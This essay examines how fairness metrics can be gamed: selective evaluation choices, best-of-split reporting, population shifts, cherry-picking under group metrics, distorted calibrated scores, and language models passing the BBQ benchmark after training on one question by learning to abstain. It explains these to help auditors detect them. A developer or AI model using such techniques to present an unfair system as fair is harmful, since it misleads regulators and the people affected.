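Simson and colleagues measured how far a score can move when only the evaluation changes. They borrowed a method from psychology, where teams given the same data had reached very different results because each made its own choices along the way. A multiverse analysis computes a result under every plausible combination of such choices, known as a universe, and reports the whole spread. Their version for algorithms has six steps:

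1. list the decisions that go into building and testing the model, with the plausible options for each
2. combine the options into a grid of all possible universes
3. run the analysis in every universe
4. look at how much the fairness score varies
5. calculate how much of the variation each decision accounts for
6. examine the most important decisions in detail.

They applied this to models that predict which low-income Americans under 65 have public health insurance. The fairness score was the equalized odds difference by race, which runs from 0 (perfectly equal error rates) to 1. Nine decisions about building the model, such as whether it could use race, how to band people's ages and which of four learning algorithms to use, gave 61,440 different models. Their scores covered the entire range. Fairness was only weakly correlated with predictive performance (about 0.15 on one common measure),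 so a developer could often find a fairer model that predicted almost as well.

Simson and colleagues then evaluated each finished model in 28 ways, without changing any of its predictions. The 28 ways come from three choices:

- compare white people with everyone else as one group, or compare every racial group with every other and take the largest gap (two options)
- leave out any racial groups that the developer had dropped from the training data, or keep them (two options)
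- use all the test data or one of six subsets, such as only people in Los Angeles or only US citizens (seven options).

The lowest and highest scores were at least 0.9 apart for 94.51% of the models, and exactly 0 and 1 for 5.80%. Someone who controlled the evaluation could therefore have presented almost any of these models as nearly fair or as very unfair.

One model, chosen because its scores varied by a typical amount, got 0.638 when the researchers kept everyone in the data and compared all racial groups separately. They write that it could reach a perfect 0, although the lowest score in their detailed breakdown is 0.02. The table shows the range across the seven sets of test data.

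| | Two smallest racial groups left out | All racial groups kept |
|---|---|---|
| White people compared with everyone else | 0.02 to 0.48 | 0.02 to 0.48 |
| Every racial group compared separately | 0.33 to 1.00 | 0.38 to 1.00 |

Merging the minorities made the largest difference. When no groups were dropped, it lowered the score by 0.36 to 0.79, depending on the test data. Part of this reduction comes from the same averaging that hid the employer's treatment of black applicants. The rest comes from how the score is calculated. The score is the largest gap between any two groups, and nine racial groups form 36 pairs, while merging leaves only one.

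Tiny groups make the higher scores hard to trust as well. The two smallest racial groups made up only 0.33% of the data, but leaving them out cut the score from about 0.64 to between 0.33 and 0.41 on three of the seven test sets. If only one person in a group has public insurance, the group's true positive rate must be either 0% or 100%, so two such groups can produce a score of 1.00. A score of 0.02 therefore greatly understates this model's unfairness, but 0.638 may overstate it. For the smallest groups, it would be more accurate to report that there is not enough information.

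### What publishing every result can prevent

Simson and colleagues recommend that developers publish the complete results of a multiverse analysis alongside the system. This defeats the simplest kind of hacking, because readers who see all 28 scores will not take 0.02 for a fair summary. The analysis also takes little computation, since a developer can evaluate a finished model in 28 ways without retraining it. Even for the full grid of 61,440 models, a random 1% sample was enough to identify the most important decisions.

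Publication does less to restrain a developer who also writes the list of choices. The median of the 28 scores for the model above is about 0.37. If the developer added another way of merging minorities that gave the same scores as the existing one, the median of the resulting 42 scores would be 0.21. If the developer left out the separate comparison of racial groups, the median would be 0.02. The share of universes in which a model looks fair is therefore not the probability that it is fair, and a chart of the spread without labels could be a form of fairness hacking. Readers need to know which choices produced each score so that they can ignore scores based on choices they find indefensible.

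Some of the choices are indefensible. Simson and colleagues include leaving out racial groups as an option but strongly discourage it. Scores from separate comparisons that keep all groups still range widely, from 0.38 to 1.00, but none of them would support a claim that the model is fair.

The method would also work very well for finding the most flattering evaluation, a use its inventors explicitly warn against. Their figures come from one dataset and three evaluation choices, so the 94.51% is not an estimate of how easily someone could fairness-hack a typical model.

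### The same questions in 22 layouts

Anyone testing a language model also has to choose how to lay out the questions, because the layout can change the model's answers. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, put the same questions to 13 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 22 layouts. They combined 11 ways of presenting the answer options, such as letters, numbers or bullets, with two orders of reply, answer first or reasoning first. They ran each layout five times because a model's answers also vary from run to run.

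On BBQ, the benchmark of questions about social stereotypes, layout accounted for a median of 61% of the variation in the bias score for ambiguous questions and 55% for questions that include enough evidence to answer. These medians are taken across models and question categories. With 22 layouts and five runs each, chance alone would produce about 19% if layout made no difference, so layout does affect the score.

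A large share of the variation in scores can still be a small amount. Tang and colleagues report a 57-fold difference between the most and least biased scores of one model, GLM 4.7 Flash, on questions about physical appearance. The scores were 0.122 and −0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the ratio is large mainly because the second score is close to zero. A difference of 0.12 would still let a company choose whether to report a lean towards stereotypes or none. Rankings changed more than scores did. In some categories, models moved from one end of the table to the other depending on the layout, so a company could look for a layout in which its model beat its competitors.

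*Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* proposes that every audit come with a "Fairness Card" listing the prompts, the settings for generating answers, the treatment of refusals, and the rules or people that scored the answers. If a model refuses most questions about one group, for example, an auditor who discards refusals and one who counts them as failures may reach opposite conclusions, and a reader who sees only the final score can't tell which method was used. The card would show how refusals were treated, but it wouldn't settle which method is right.

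### Why the best of ten results is misleading

A developer can also keep the evaluation fixed and vary the model, which is the setting for d-hacking. D-hacking arises because every measured gap is the true gap plus an error that depends on who happens to be in the test data.

Suppose ten models all have a true gap of ten points, and the errors have a standard deviation of four points. If the errors are normally distributed and independent, the lowest of the ten results will on average be 1.54 standard deviations below the true gap:

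10 − 1.54 × 4 = 3.8 points

There is also a 67% chance that at least one of the ten models will have a measured unfairness below five points. A developer who publishes the lowest result has calculated it correctly, but that model is just as unfair as the other nine.

Real models do differ, so it is worthwhile to try several. Suppose the true gaps average ten points with a standard deviation of three, and the measurement errors again have a standard deviation of four. The measured gaps then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the lowest of ten is on average 10 − 1.54 × 5 = 2.3 points. Only 9/25 of the variance comes from real differences between the models, so only 9/25 of the apparent improvement is real, and the chosen model's true gap averages 7.2 points. The developer has found a fairer model than average but reports less than a third of its actual gap. Testing that model on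 new people would correct the figure, provided the developer runs the test once and publishes the result whatever it is.

### The d-hacking experiments

Black and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 2,754 mortgage applications from the Boston area. They trained four kinds of model, using a method designed to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. They repeated this ten times, each time training on a different random 80% of the applications and testing on the other 20%. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

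| Model | Average over ten splits | One of the ten splits |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.08 | 6.74 |
| Decision tree | 10.61 | 12.79 |
| Random forest | 9.47 | 10.92 |
| Support vector machine | 9.01 | 8.40 |

Logistic regression had by far the largest average gap, but on one split it looked like the fairest of the four. A developer who tested only on that split would have chosen logistic regression by mistake, and a dishonest developer who preferred it for other reasons could have run all ten splits and published only that result.

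Black and colleagues selected this split because logistic regression did best on it, so the experiment shows that such a split can exist but doesn't show that developers will often encounter one. The researchers trained a new model on every split, so the average of 20.08 points describes the training method rather than any single model. The model that scored 6.74 may have treated men and women more equally than the other nine did, or it may have been tested on an easy set of applicants. Only testing the same model on other applicants could show which explanation is right.

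The second dataset, of 1,000 German credit applicants, provides weaker evidence. Logistic regression again had the largest average gap, 9.22 points, and the smallest gap on one split, 0.80. But the other three models averaged between 8.13 and 8.92 points, and each test used only 200 people. If 100 were men and 100 were women, and a perfectly fair model approved half of each on average, chance would produce a typical gap of 5.6 points. The averages are too close to show that logistic regression was worse.

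Even with more sophisticated training, the model with the largest average gap could look fairest on a single split. When Black and colleagues used the subgroup method of Kearns and colleagues on the German data, logistic regression had the smallest gap on the first of five splits (below one point) but the largest average gap (9.85). Among neural networks on the Boston data, the one with the largest average gap, more than twice the smallest average, had the smallest gap on one of the ten splits.

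They recommend that developers treat fairness as carefully as they already treat accuracy, by testing on several splits and reporting confidence intervals. Developers should also record every analysis they run and say in advance which one will count. In regulated fields, Black and colleagues suggest that the regulator test models on data about people that firms have not seen. With enough attempts, developers can gradually fit their models even to hidden test data, so the regulator would need to replace it regularly.

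### When the population changes

Testing on ten splits doesn't show how fair a model is in a different population, because all ten come from the same data. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above a fixed level. In the city, 60% of group A and 55% of group B earn enough, so the gap in approval rates is five points. In the surrounding countryside, the figures are 70% and 40%, so the same rule produces a gap of 30 points. If the lender operates in both places, it could test only in the city and report five points as its model's gap.

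Black and colleagues found a change nearly as large in a separate test. They trained the four kinds of model on applications from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then used them on applications from a more rural part of the Boston area. They did the same with models that predict income, which they trained in California and used in Tennessee. The table shows the gaps between men and women, again in percentage points.

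| Model | Suffolk County | More rural area | California | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8.69 | 30.63 | 3.52 | 9.66 |
| Decision tree | 6.81 | 12.07 | 7.83 | 10.22 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 5.94 | 8.81 | 12.74 |
| Support vector machine | 1.12 | 2.68 | 3.26 | 11.48 |

Every gap grew. Logistic regression already looked worst in Suffolk County, so a developer who wanted the fairest model would not have chosen it. A developer who chose it anyway would have expected a gap less than a third as large as the one that appeared in the rural area. The model's accuracy rose from 82% to 92%, so a lender that monitored only accuracy would have concluded that the move had gone well.

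The model ranked fairest also changed. In the original test in Suffolk County, which includes Boston, random forest beat the support vector machine by 0.1 points, a difference far too small to measure with so few applicants. The support vector machine came first in the California test, by a similarly narrow margin, and third in Tennessee.

Black and colleagues cite larger experiments by Ding and colleagues, who found that training a model on data from one American state and testing it on data from another could make it either more or less fair. This unpredictability helps a firm that can choose where to run its test, and a firm that sells the same model to many customers may have many options. Black and colleagues propose that such vendors give customers a simple tool for checking fairness on their own data.

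Some of the standard advice on building fair models is just as sensitive to the data. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined eight common practices on six datasets. For each dataset, they used algorithms that infer a causal diagram from the data. These algorithms often can't determine the direction of every arrow, so several diagrams fit equally well. The researchers generated artificial data from the different diagrams and checked whether each practice had the same effect across them.

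A practice that improved fairness on one dataset often failed to do so on another. In a model that predicts income, removing gender from the inputs reduced the gap in true positive rates between men and women by 0.13 under one diagram and increased it by 0.09 under another. Methods that adjust a trained model's decisions for fairness were unreliable in most cases. Some practices held up better, including certain settings for logistic regression. Because the program searches for pairs of datasets that give conflicting results, the findings show that a practice can fail, but not how often it will. They still undermine a company's claim to fairness if its proof is that it removed gender and it hasn't measured the effect on its own customers.

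### Passing a benchmark after one example

Even a single test of a single model can mislead if the company claims more than the test covers. This is a particular risk for language models, because people use the same model to write references, screen job applicants and answer medical questions, while a benchmark covers only a few kinds of task. Paraschou and colleagues describe BBQ as the standard fairness test for language models, and researchers also use it to judge whether new training methods reduce bias.

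Each BBQ question offers three answers: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and "unknown". *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) describes four measures that BBQ's creators proposed: accuracy on ambiguous questions, accuracy on questions with enough evidence, and a bias score for each kind. A bias score near zero means the model leans neither towards stereotypes nor against them. A model that answers at random will also score near zero, so if a company publishes the bias score without the accuracy, readers can't tell whether the model is just guessing.

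High accuracy can be misleading too. In *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks*, Deng, Arif and colleagues (2026) trained the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, on a single BBQ question. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model writes several answers to the question and the training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In a separate experiment, they left the model unchanged and included one solved question in the prompt. The table compares the results, in percent correct, with those of the assistant version, which had been through large-scale training on human feedback. StereoSet is another benchmark of stereotypes.

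| Version of Qwen 2.5 7B | BBQ | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 79.9 | 27.6 |
| Trained on one BBQ question (average of eight attempts) | 91.8 | 39.8 |
| Trained on one BBQ question (best BBQ score of the eight) | 92.9 | 43.0 |
| One solved BBQ question in the prompt | 99.0 | 78.3 |
| Assistant | 96.1 | 56.7 |

Deng and colleagues emphasise the 92.9% result, which is the best of eight attempts that each used a different question. This is a mild case of keeping the best run, and it matters little here because the average is only 1.1 points lower. On average, training on one question closed about three-quarters of the gap between the base model and the assistant, and with one example in the prompt, the model scored higher than the assistant.

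Their most striking result is less convincing. Another base model, Mistral 7B, went from 0.0% to 97.8% after training on one question. Guessing among three answers would give about 33%, so a score of zero suggests that the model wasn't giving its answers in the required format. Some of the improvement may come from learning that format. This is much less of a concern for Qwen's base model, which was already right 79.9% of the time.

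### What a pass leaves untested

Deng and colleagues traced the improvement to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. From one example, the model learned to check the text for evidence about the people in the question and to answer "Not enough information" if there was none. It applied this rule to every category of question, whichever group the original example was about. The improvement remained when the researchers shuffled the answer options, so the model had not just learned to pick a particular position.

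The rule works because, as *BBQ* (2021) explains, every template has a version with the necessary evidence and a version without it. A model that always answered "unknown" would get only half of the full benchmark right, because it would fail every question with evidence. But a model that abstained when evidence was missing and otherwise named the person the text pointed to could get everything right, even if it had learned stereotypes.

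For example, a model with this rule would decline to guess whether a male or female teacher is better with small children. If a preschool then asks it to rank ten equally qualified applicants, or to write a reference for each, the rule doesn't help, because neither task has a "not enough information" option. Any association between women and childcare that the model learned in training could still influence the result, and a BBQ score of 99% is not evidence against this.

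These results also don't show that Qwen would rank the applicants unfairly, or that commercial assistants get their high scores through the same shortcut. Declining to guess about people without evidence is also part of treating them fairly. A model that fails BBQ by repeatedly choosing the stereotyped answer has a problem that its developer should fix. If a model passes, that is much weaker evidence that it is fair, because it can pass without having changed in any other way.

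Adding more benchmarks may not help much. Training on one BBQ question also raised Qwen's scores on the four other benchmarks that Deng and colleagues tried, including StereoSet. If all five reward abstaining, a company that reports five good scores has shown only that its model abstains.

Changing a benchmark's questions slightly can reveal more than running another benchmark of the same kind. In *Breaking the Benchmark*, Miandoab, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2025) slightly altered BBQ's questions and found that language models, including leading ones, became more likely to give stereotyped answers. The effect was stronger for groups that researchers have studied less. A developer who reports results only for the original questions would miss this.

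Tang and colleagues propose testing how models behave in conversation. They have two copies of a model discuss a question, tell one copy that it is, for instance, a Black physician, and measure how readily each copy adopts the other's answer when they disagree. Across eight million conversations, they found that each model reacted to identity in its own way and did so consistently across benchmarks. This method avoids rewarding a model for memorising a rule about when to abstain. But it measures only how models yield to each other in discussion, so a company that sells a model for screening job applicants would still have to test it on job applications.

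## Satisfying a metric with unfair individual decisions

A firm can pass a fairness test that uses a sensible metric, the right groups and suitable test data by changing which people it selects. Group metrics compare totals, such as the number of people in group B who get a loan. If a lender approves one member of group B instead of another, B's selection rate stays the same, even if the rejected applicant was far more likely to repay.

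Suppose the lender can sort the applicants in each group into two levels by their chance of repaying. In group A, 600 people have an 80% chance and 400 have a 30% chance. In group B, 300 have an 80% chance and 700 have about a 9% chance. The lender approves 300 people from each group. In A, it picks them from those with an 80% chance, and 240 of them repay. In B, it could choose in several ways.

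| How the lender chooses 300 people in group B | Selection rate | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|
| From those with an 80% chance | 30% | 240 |
| At random | 30% | 90 |
| From those with a 9% chance | 30% | about 26 |

All three satisfy statistical parity. After the third, the lender could cite B's bad repayment record as a reason to stop lending to the group. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and note that a less malicious firm could produce the same record by choosing borrowers from B at random. Something similar apparently happens in hiring, where some firms that face audits make sure to interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones.

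Dwork and colleagues describe two other ways to treat a group badly while satisfying statistical parity. An employer may misjudge a group out of ignorance. If the most talented students in one culture study engineering and those in another study finance, an employer that looks only for finance graduates will miss the best people in the first culture, even if it hires equally from both. A firm can also target the wrong part of a group, for instance by showing a job advertisement to equal shares of men and women but choosing women who are unlikely to be interested.

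Researchers use "cherry-picking" to mean choosing worse candidates over better ones from the same group. Favier and Calders (2024), in *When Fairness Optimization Goes Wrong*, give the example of an employer who hires the top five men and five random women. This is unfair to the best women, and the weaker performance of the women hired may confirm a prejudice against women.

### Calibrated scores that shut out a group

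*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows that decisions can also be unfair under calibration, even though calibration concerns the score each person receives. The paper describes a hypothetical bank that wants to avoid lending to black applicants, who tend to live in areas with high default rates. Within each area, black and white applicants default about equally often, so the bank's scores will be calibrated even if it scores people by area alone and ignores their income and credit history. In a practice closely resembling redlining, the bank can then refuse nearly all black applicants, including many it would have approved if it had looked at their finances.

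The lender can do the same thing more directly. It keeps its scores for group A, which are 80% for 600 people and 30% for 400. For group B, it discards its detailed information and gives all 1,000 people the group's average score of 30%. Among people with a score of 30%, 30% would repay in both groups (120 of 400 in A and 300 of 1,000 in B). The scores are calibrated, but with a cutoff of 50%, the lender approves 600 people in A and nobody in B.

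Averaging can also favour a group. If the lender gave everyone in A that group's average of 60%, all 1,000 would pass the cutoff. It could then approve everyone in A and no one in B, using calibrated scores that depend only on a person's group.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also warn about scores that come in a few broad categories. In the next example, the lender sorts a different set of applicants into good risks, whom it approves, and poor risks, whom it refuses. The percentages are the applicants' chances of repaying.

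| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good risk | 100 people at 90%, 100 at 70% | 100 people at 80% |
| Poor risk | 100 people at 50% | 100 people at 70%, 100 at 30% |

The categories are calibrated because, in each group, 80% of good risks and 50% of poor risks would repay. But people with a 70% chance of repaying get a loan if they belong to group A and are refused one if they belong to group B.

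Other metrics would show that the lender with averaged scores approves 80% of good borrowers in A and none in B. But the lender could reply that it cannot tell who in B is a good borrower. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* points out that an auditor cannot detect this kind of manipulation from scores and outcomes alone, so the auditor would need the information that the lender threw away.

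Discarding information can improve a metric. Corbett-Davies and Goel used the Broward County data to predict arrests for violent crime and applied a rule that detained anyone whose risk was above 25%. Under this rule, black defendants had a higher false positive rate than white defendants. They then merged low-risk and high-risk black defendants into ever larger groups and gave each person the average risk of their group. Since the average for all black defendants was about 21%, this moved many people below the cutoff.

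The false positive rates became equal only when the scores for black defendants were barely better than guessing. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The AUC for black defendants fell from 76% to 57%, and those whom the rule still detained were no longer the riskiest but were selected largely by chance.

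### Cherry-picking without malice

A program can cherry-pick even if nobody intends it to, as Favier and Calders (2025) prove in *Cherry on the Cake*. They consider a program that knows each person's true probability of having the outcome and looks for the model with the highest value of:

performance − |F(group A) − F(group B)|

Performance can be any measure that never falls when the model correctly identifies more people with the outcome and more without it. F is the rate that the fairness metric compares, such as the true positive rate. A model cherry-picks if it gives the favourable decision to one person but denies it to someone in the same group who has a higher probability of the outcome.

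For statistical parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates, Favier and Calders prove that at least one of the best models does not cherry-pick. The program can find it by setting a separate cutoff for each group. This guarantee does not hold when F is a rate like PPV, which always rises when the model gets more people of both kinds right. For these rates, they prove that with some division of the population into groups and some measure of performance, every best model cherry-picks. The proof assumes that people vary continuously, with no large blocks of identical applicants, and that F is not the same for all the most accurate models.

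Their example is a university that has to equalize the graduation rates of the men and women it admits, which amounts to predictive parity. Suppose 70% of admitted men graduate, compared with 90 of the 100 admitted women. The university could lower its standard and admit another 200 women, each with a 60% chance of graduating. Then 210 of 300 women would graduate, or 70%. It could instead admit 40 women with a 20% chance, so that 98 of 140 would graduate, which is also 70%. The second option needs 160 fewer places, but it passes over 200 women much better qualified than the 40 it admits.

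A university that counts each place as a cost might prefer the second option. With the objective that Favier and Calders use, however, this happens only if a place costs more than 70% of what a graduate is worth. The university would then lose on the average man it admits, and its best choice, as they acknowledge, would be to admit no women. They say that other objectives could make cherry-picking the best option. The example shows how the incentive works but is not a likely admissions policy.

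*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) had already shown that predictive parity can make it optimal to select the least promising members of a group. This can happen to a lender that simply wants to maximize profit. Suppose 80% of the approved applicants in a large group repay, and a small group has 100 applicants, of whom 60 have a 90% chance of repaying and 40 have a 75% chance. The lender would profit from approving all 100, but 84% of them would repay, and predictive parity requires the rate to match the large group's 80%. To lower the rate, the lender has to reject some of the best applicants. It can then approve at most 60 people, made up of all 40 with a 75% chance and only 20 with a 90% chance. It could instead raise its standard for the large group, but this would cost more if that group is big enough.

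Adding requirements can make the problem worse. Baumann and colleagues find that if the lender must also make refusals equally reliable across groups, the best rule treats people unfairly within every group except one. Equalized odds can also force a lender to cherry-pick. In Reich and Vijaykumar's scheme combining equalized odds with calibrated scores, the lender approved 240 good and 210 bad borrowers in group B. To reach those totals with the two levels of applicant in B described above, it would have to refuse 18 of the 300 people with an 80% chance of repaying and approve 168 of the 700 with a 9% chance.

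How often this happens in practice is unknown. The proof in *Cherry on the Cake* uses a minority for which predictions are somewhat less accurate than for the majority. Favier and Calders expect this to be common because data about marginalized groups are often poorer. They did not measure how often it occurs, which they say would require almost perfect knowledge of people's true probabilities.

### Goodhart's law

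Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, argue that fairness metrics are particularly sensitive to this problem. Equal selection rates are some evidence that a model treats groups alike if it wasn't trained to produce them. If it was, they mainly show that the training worked, and a model can reach equal rates in many ways.

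Weerts and colleagues also point out that pursuing a metric can hurt the people it was meant to protect. A loan harms a borrower who can't repay it. When the lender chose the 300 people in B least likely to repay, about 274 of them would have defaulted, so it would have harmed most of those it approved as well as the good borrowers it refused.

In *Reranking individuals* (2024), Goethals, Favier and Calders used five datasets to test seven methods for making models fairer. One method, Learning Fair Representations, transforms the data before training to remove information about the protected attribute. The table shows its effect on a model that predicts which Americans earn more than $50,000 a year.

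| | Original model | After the method |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in selection rates between men and women | 26.0 points | 0.5 points |
| Gap in true positive rates | 13.9 points | 0.0 points |
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 76.6% |
| Share of people predicted to have a high income | 24.7% | 0.5% |
| AUC among women | 81.1% | 50.1% |
| AUC among men | 82.6% | 50.8% |

The new model predicted a high income for hardly anyone, which left little room for a gap, and within each sex it ranked people no better than chance. Its accuracy is unimpressive too, because predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time. Yet a developer who published only the first three rows could claim to have nearly eliminated both gaps while losing four points of accuracy.

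This result is extreme. The researchers used the default settings for every method, so careful tuning might have avoided it. Another method, designed to preserve the order within each group, changed the rankings much less. But every method that altered the data or the training changed the order of people within groups to some extent.

Some fairness methods change randomly chosen decisions after training, so the same applicant might get a loan on one run and be refused on the next. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) shows that fairness methods can make this arbitrariness worse while group fairness and accuracy look good. It proposes combining several models to get more consistent predictions. This would help applicants who were refused by chance, but not those in group B whom the lender refuses every time.

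### Comparing individuals

One proposed repair is to compare people directly. Individual fairness, as Dwork and colleagues define it, requires a measure of how different any two people are for the purpose of the decision, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. If d(x, y) is the distance between applicants x and y, and M(x) is the probability that x gets a loan, a fair lender must satisfy the following for every pair:

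|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If two applicants are 0.05 apart, for example, their chances of getting a loan can differ by at most five percentage points. If the measure treats people with the same chance of repaying as identical, the lender can't approve applicants with an 80% chance in A and refuse those with the same chance in B. The lender can still pursue profit in any way that respects these limits.

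The distances are hard to find. With 2,000 applicants there are almost two million pairs, and Dwork and colleagues describe justifying the measure as one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. Carey and Wu add that people who are similar for one decision may not be similar for another, so someone has to define the measure separately for each context. *Fairness in Learning* uses expected reward as the measure, which for a lender could be the chance of repayment. This is much simpler, but it again relies on accurate estimates. The lender's averaged scores make everyone in B look identical, so refusing all of them would count as treating similar people alike.

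Dwork and colleagues therefore want the measure to be public, and expect that a regulator or civil rights organization would usually supply it. The firm also must not choose which pairs to compare. They describe a bank that answers a charge of discrimination by pointing to a better-qualified majority applicant it also refused. By refusing one good customer, the bank could answer every complaint with the same example.

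Even with an accurate measure, individual fairness can let a firm exclude most of a group. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, as do an equal number of people in the majority. A lender that shows a hostile advertisement to everyone with a low score will drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority, while treating similar people identically.

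To prevent this, Dwork and colleagues propose combining individual fairness with statistical parity. Their method matches members of the minority with members of the majority, keeping the total distance between them as small as possible, and gives each person the treatment of their matches. It therefore relies heavily on comparisons between the groups, which they say may be less reliable than comparisons within a group. Requiring only parity between groups and similar treatment within them would not be enough, because the lender could still approve the people in B with a 9% chance and refuse those with an 80% chance.

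### Checking the choices within each group

A simpler approach is to check whether a firm selects the best candidates in each group. Baumann and colleagues define within-group fairness as requiring that everyone who gets the favourable decision has a higher probability of the outcome than anyone in the same group who doesn't. An auditor could combine this with statistical parity or equal opportunity, since the best model can satisfy either metric without choosing weaker candidates over stronger ones in the same group.

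Favier and Calders recommend first building well-calibrated scores, then choosing a cutoff for each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel generally prefer the same cutoff for everyone, as in Model 1, because separate cutoffs hold people with the same risk to different standards. They also note that American courts treat government decisions based explicitly on race as presumptively suspect.

Both approaches depend on scores that haven't been distorted. The lender that gave everyone in B a score of 30% would pass a test for cherry-picking based on its own scores, because it never chooses someone with a lower score over someone with a higher one. Favier and Calders acknowledge that distorted scores could hide cherry-picking in this way.

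Goethals and colleagues check the scores themselves using the AUC within each group. The lender's AUC is 75% in group A. In group B, it is 86% with the detailed scores but 50% after averaging, which would immediately raise suspicion. A low AUC doesn't prove manipulation, because the lender might know little about group B. To find out, the auditor would have to train another model on everything in the application files. The auditor would also have to compare the scores with the final decisions, because changing decisions at random after scoring doesn't change the AUC.

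The check is also reliable only if the recorded outcomes are accurate. If an employer's performance ratings are biased against mothers, for example, a fairer model should rank some mothers above women with better ratings. Goethals and colleagues accept that changing the order within a group can be justified when there is bias within that group, so an auditor can't treat every change as a fault.

If a lender refuses everyone in group B, nobody will find out who would have repaid, so an auditor can't calculate the AUC for that group. The lender could collect this data by approving a random sample of applicants, but about 70% of those approved in group B would default.

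## How hacking differs from an honest trade-off

An honest analyst and a fairness hacker both have to choose a metric, the groups and the test data, and when base rates differ, both must usually accept a gap between groups on some metric. Suppose two lenders use Model 1, which approves 80% of good borrowers in each group but approves 30% of bad borrowers in group A and 8.6% in group B. One lender publishes all these figures and explains that it cares most about good borrowers getting loans. The other calculates them all, publishes only the 80% and calls its model fair. Because both lenders use the same model, testing it can't reveal which one is hacking.

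Meding and Hagendorff explicitly exclude trade-offs between accuracy and fairness from fairness hacking, because the right balance depends on the problem. Their advice implies that trading one fairness criterion for another is also legitimate, though they don't say so outright. They want practitioners to think in advance about which metric is appropriate, perhaps starting from a theory of justice, and to justify their decision. They also reject the idea that the impossibility theorem puts all metrics on an equal footing, because each metric rests on a moral assumption that may suit one decision and not another. On this view, the second lender has hidden the kind of moral choice that the first lender left open to dispute.

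Outsiders rarely know as much about a lender as this example provides. They can look for five signs of an honest choice:

- the lender chose the metric before it saw the results
- its reasons fit the way it uses the model
- it disclosed the unfavourable results
- it could not have avoided the remaining gap
- it would have kept the metric if the result had been the opposite.

All five are useful, but each can also mislead.

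### Timing and reasons

A lender that committed to equal opportunity in January can't have chosen it because of results that arrived in June. Meding and Hagendorff therefore suggest pre-registration, a scientific practice in which researchers publish their methods before they collect and analyse data.

But a lender can often predict which metrics will make its model look fair. A model trained to predict repayment accurately will usually be roughly calibrated in every large group, and if repayment rates differ between groups, its error rates will usually differ too. A lender that knows this can commit to calibration as its fairness metric years in advance and be fairly confident of passing.

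A late choice can also be honest. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) draws on Charles Lindblom's 1959 argument that administrators can't usefully rank their values in the abstract and instead find out what they value by comparing specific policies. A lender might commit to statistical parity, for instance, and then reasonably reconsider after learning that lowering group A's selection rate to 30% would mean refusing 240 good borrowers whom Model 1 approves. Readers can judge the change if the lender publishes the original plan and its reason for abandoning it.

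Reasons are informative when they refer to what the decision does to people. The City of Amsterdam, in *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), recommends a decision tree from the University of Chicago that works in this way. If a model selects people for help, the tree directs attention to those it wrongly leaves out. If it selects them for something unwelcome, such as a fraud investigation, the concern is with those it wrongly flags. The analyst then decides who should face an equal risk of that error:

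- everyone in the group, which means comparing the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flags
- the people the model flags, which means comparing the share of them who did nothing wrong
- the people who did nothing wrong, which means comparing false positive rates.

The tree rules out some choices. For example, a company could not easily justify assessing a fraud model only by how many fraudsters it misses in each group. But three metrics remain, and an analyst who had already seen the results could choose the most flattering one and then write a plausible justification. A firm that reports impact ratios only because a regulator asks for them may have no reason of its own for choosing them, yet not be hiding anything.

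### Disclosure and unavoidable gaps

Meding and Hagendorff worry that if analysts publish every metric, the results will contradict one another, and say that analysts should report only metrics they can justify. But they also note that showing all of them can reveal hidden moral assumptions, provided the analyst explains why some results don't count. A simple solution for a yes/no model is for the lender to headline the metric it prefers and also publish the number of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in each group. With two groups, that is only eight numbers, and a critic can use them to calculate every rate in dispute.

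A company can mislead readers even when it discloses everything. If it published 12 metrics for each of the 134 attributes in the medical spending survey, few readers would find the one result that mattered among 1,608. A company may also have an innocent reason for withholding data. Privacy law can forbid it to release individual records, and counts for a very small group may identify people.

Whether a gap was avoidable is a separate question from whether the lender was honest about it. The lender with Model 2 misleadingly blamed mathematics for a gap in true positive rates that Model 1 did not have. Model 1's gap in false positive rates is unavoidable if the lender insists on equal true positive rates and equal predictive values, but a lender that measures this gap and conceals it is still hacking.

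A lender can also be honest about a gap it could avoid. It could equalize Model 1's error rates by making 150 more bad loans to group B. If it says it has considered this and won't bear the cost, critics may call the decision selfish or wrong, but they know what the lender decided. Meding and Hagendorff don't count this kind of open trade-off between fairness and money as fairness hacking.

### If the result had been the opposite

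The lender that hid its false positive rates would presumably have published them if they had been equal and the true positive rates had not. The problem with hacking seems to be that the lender chooses the metric based on the result. Nobody can observe what it would have done with different results, but its record may offer clues. If a company defends one product with predictive parity, a second with statistical parity and a third with equal accuracy, and each time chooses the metric the product passes, this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

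A metric can be unsuitable even when the analyst sincerely believes in it. Someone who favors calibration on principle might report it for every model, including one whose developer had thrown away the information that would have identified good borrowers in group B. The report would mislead readers, even though the analyst would have used the same metric whatever the result.

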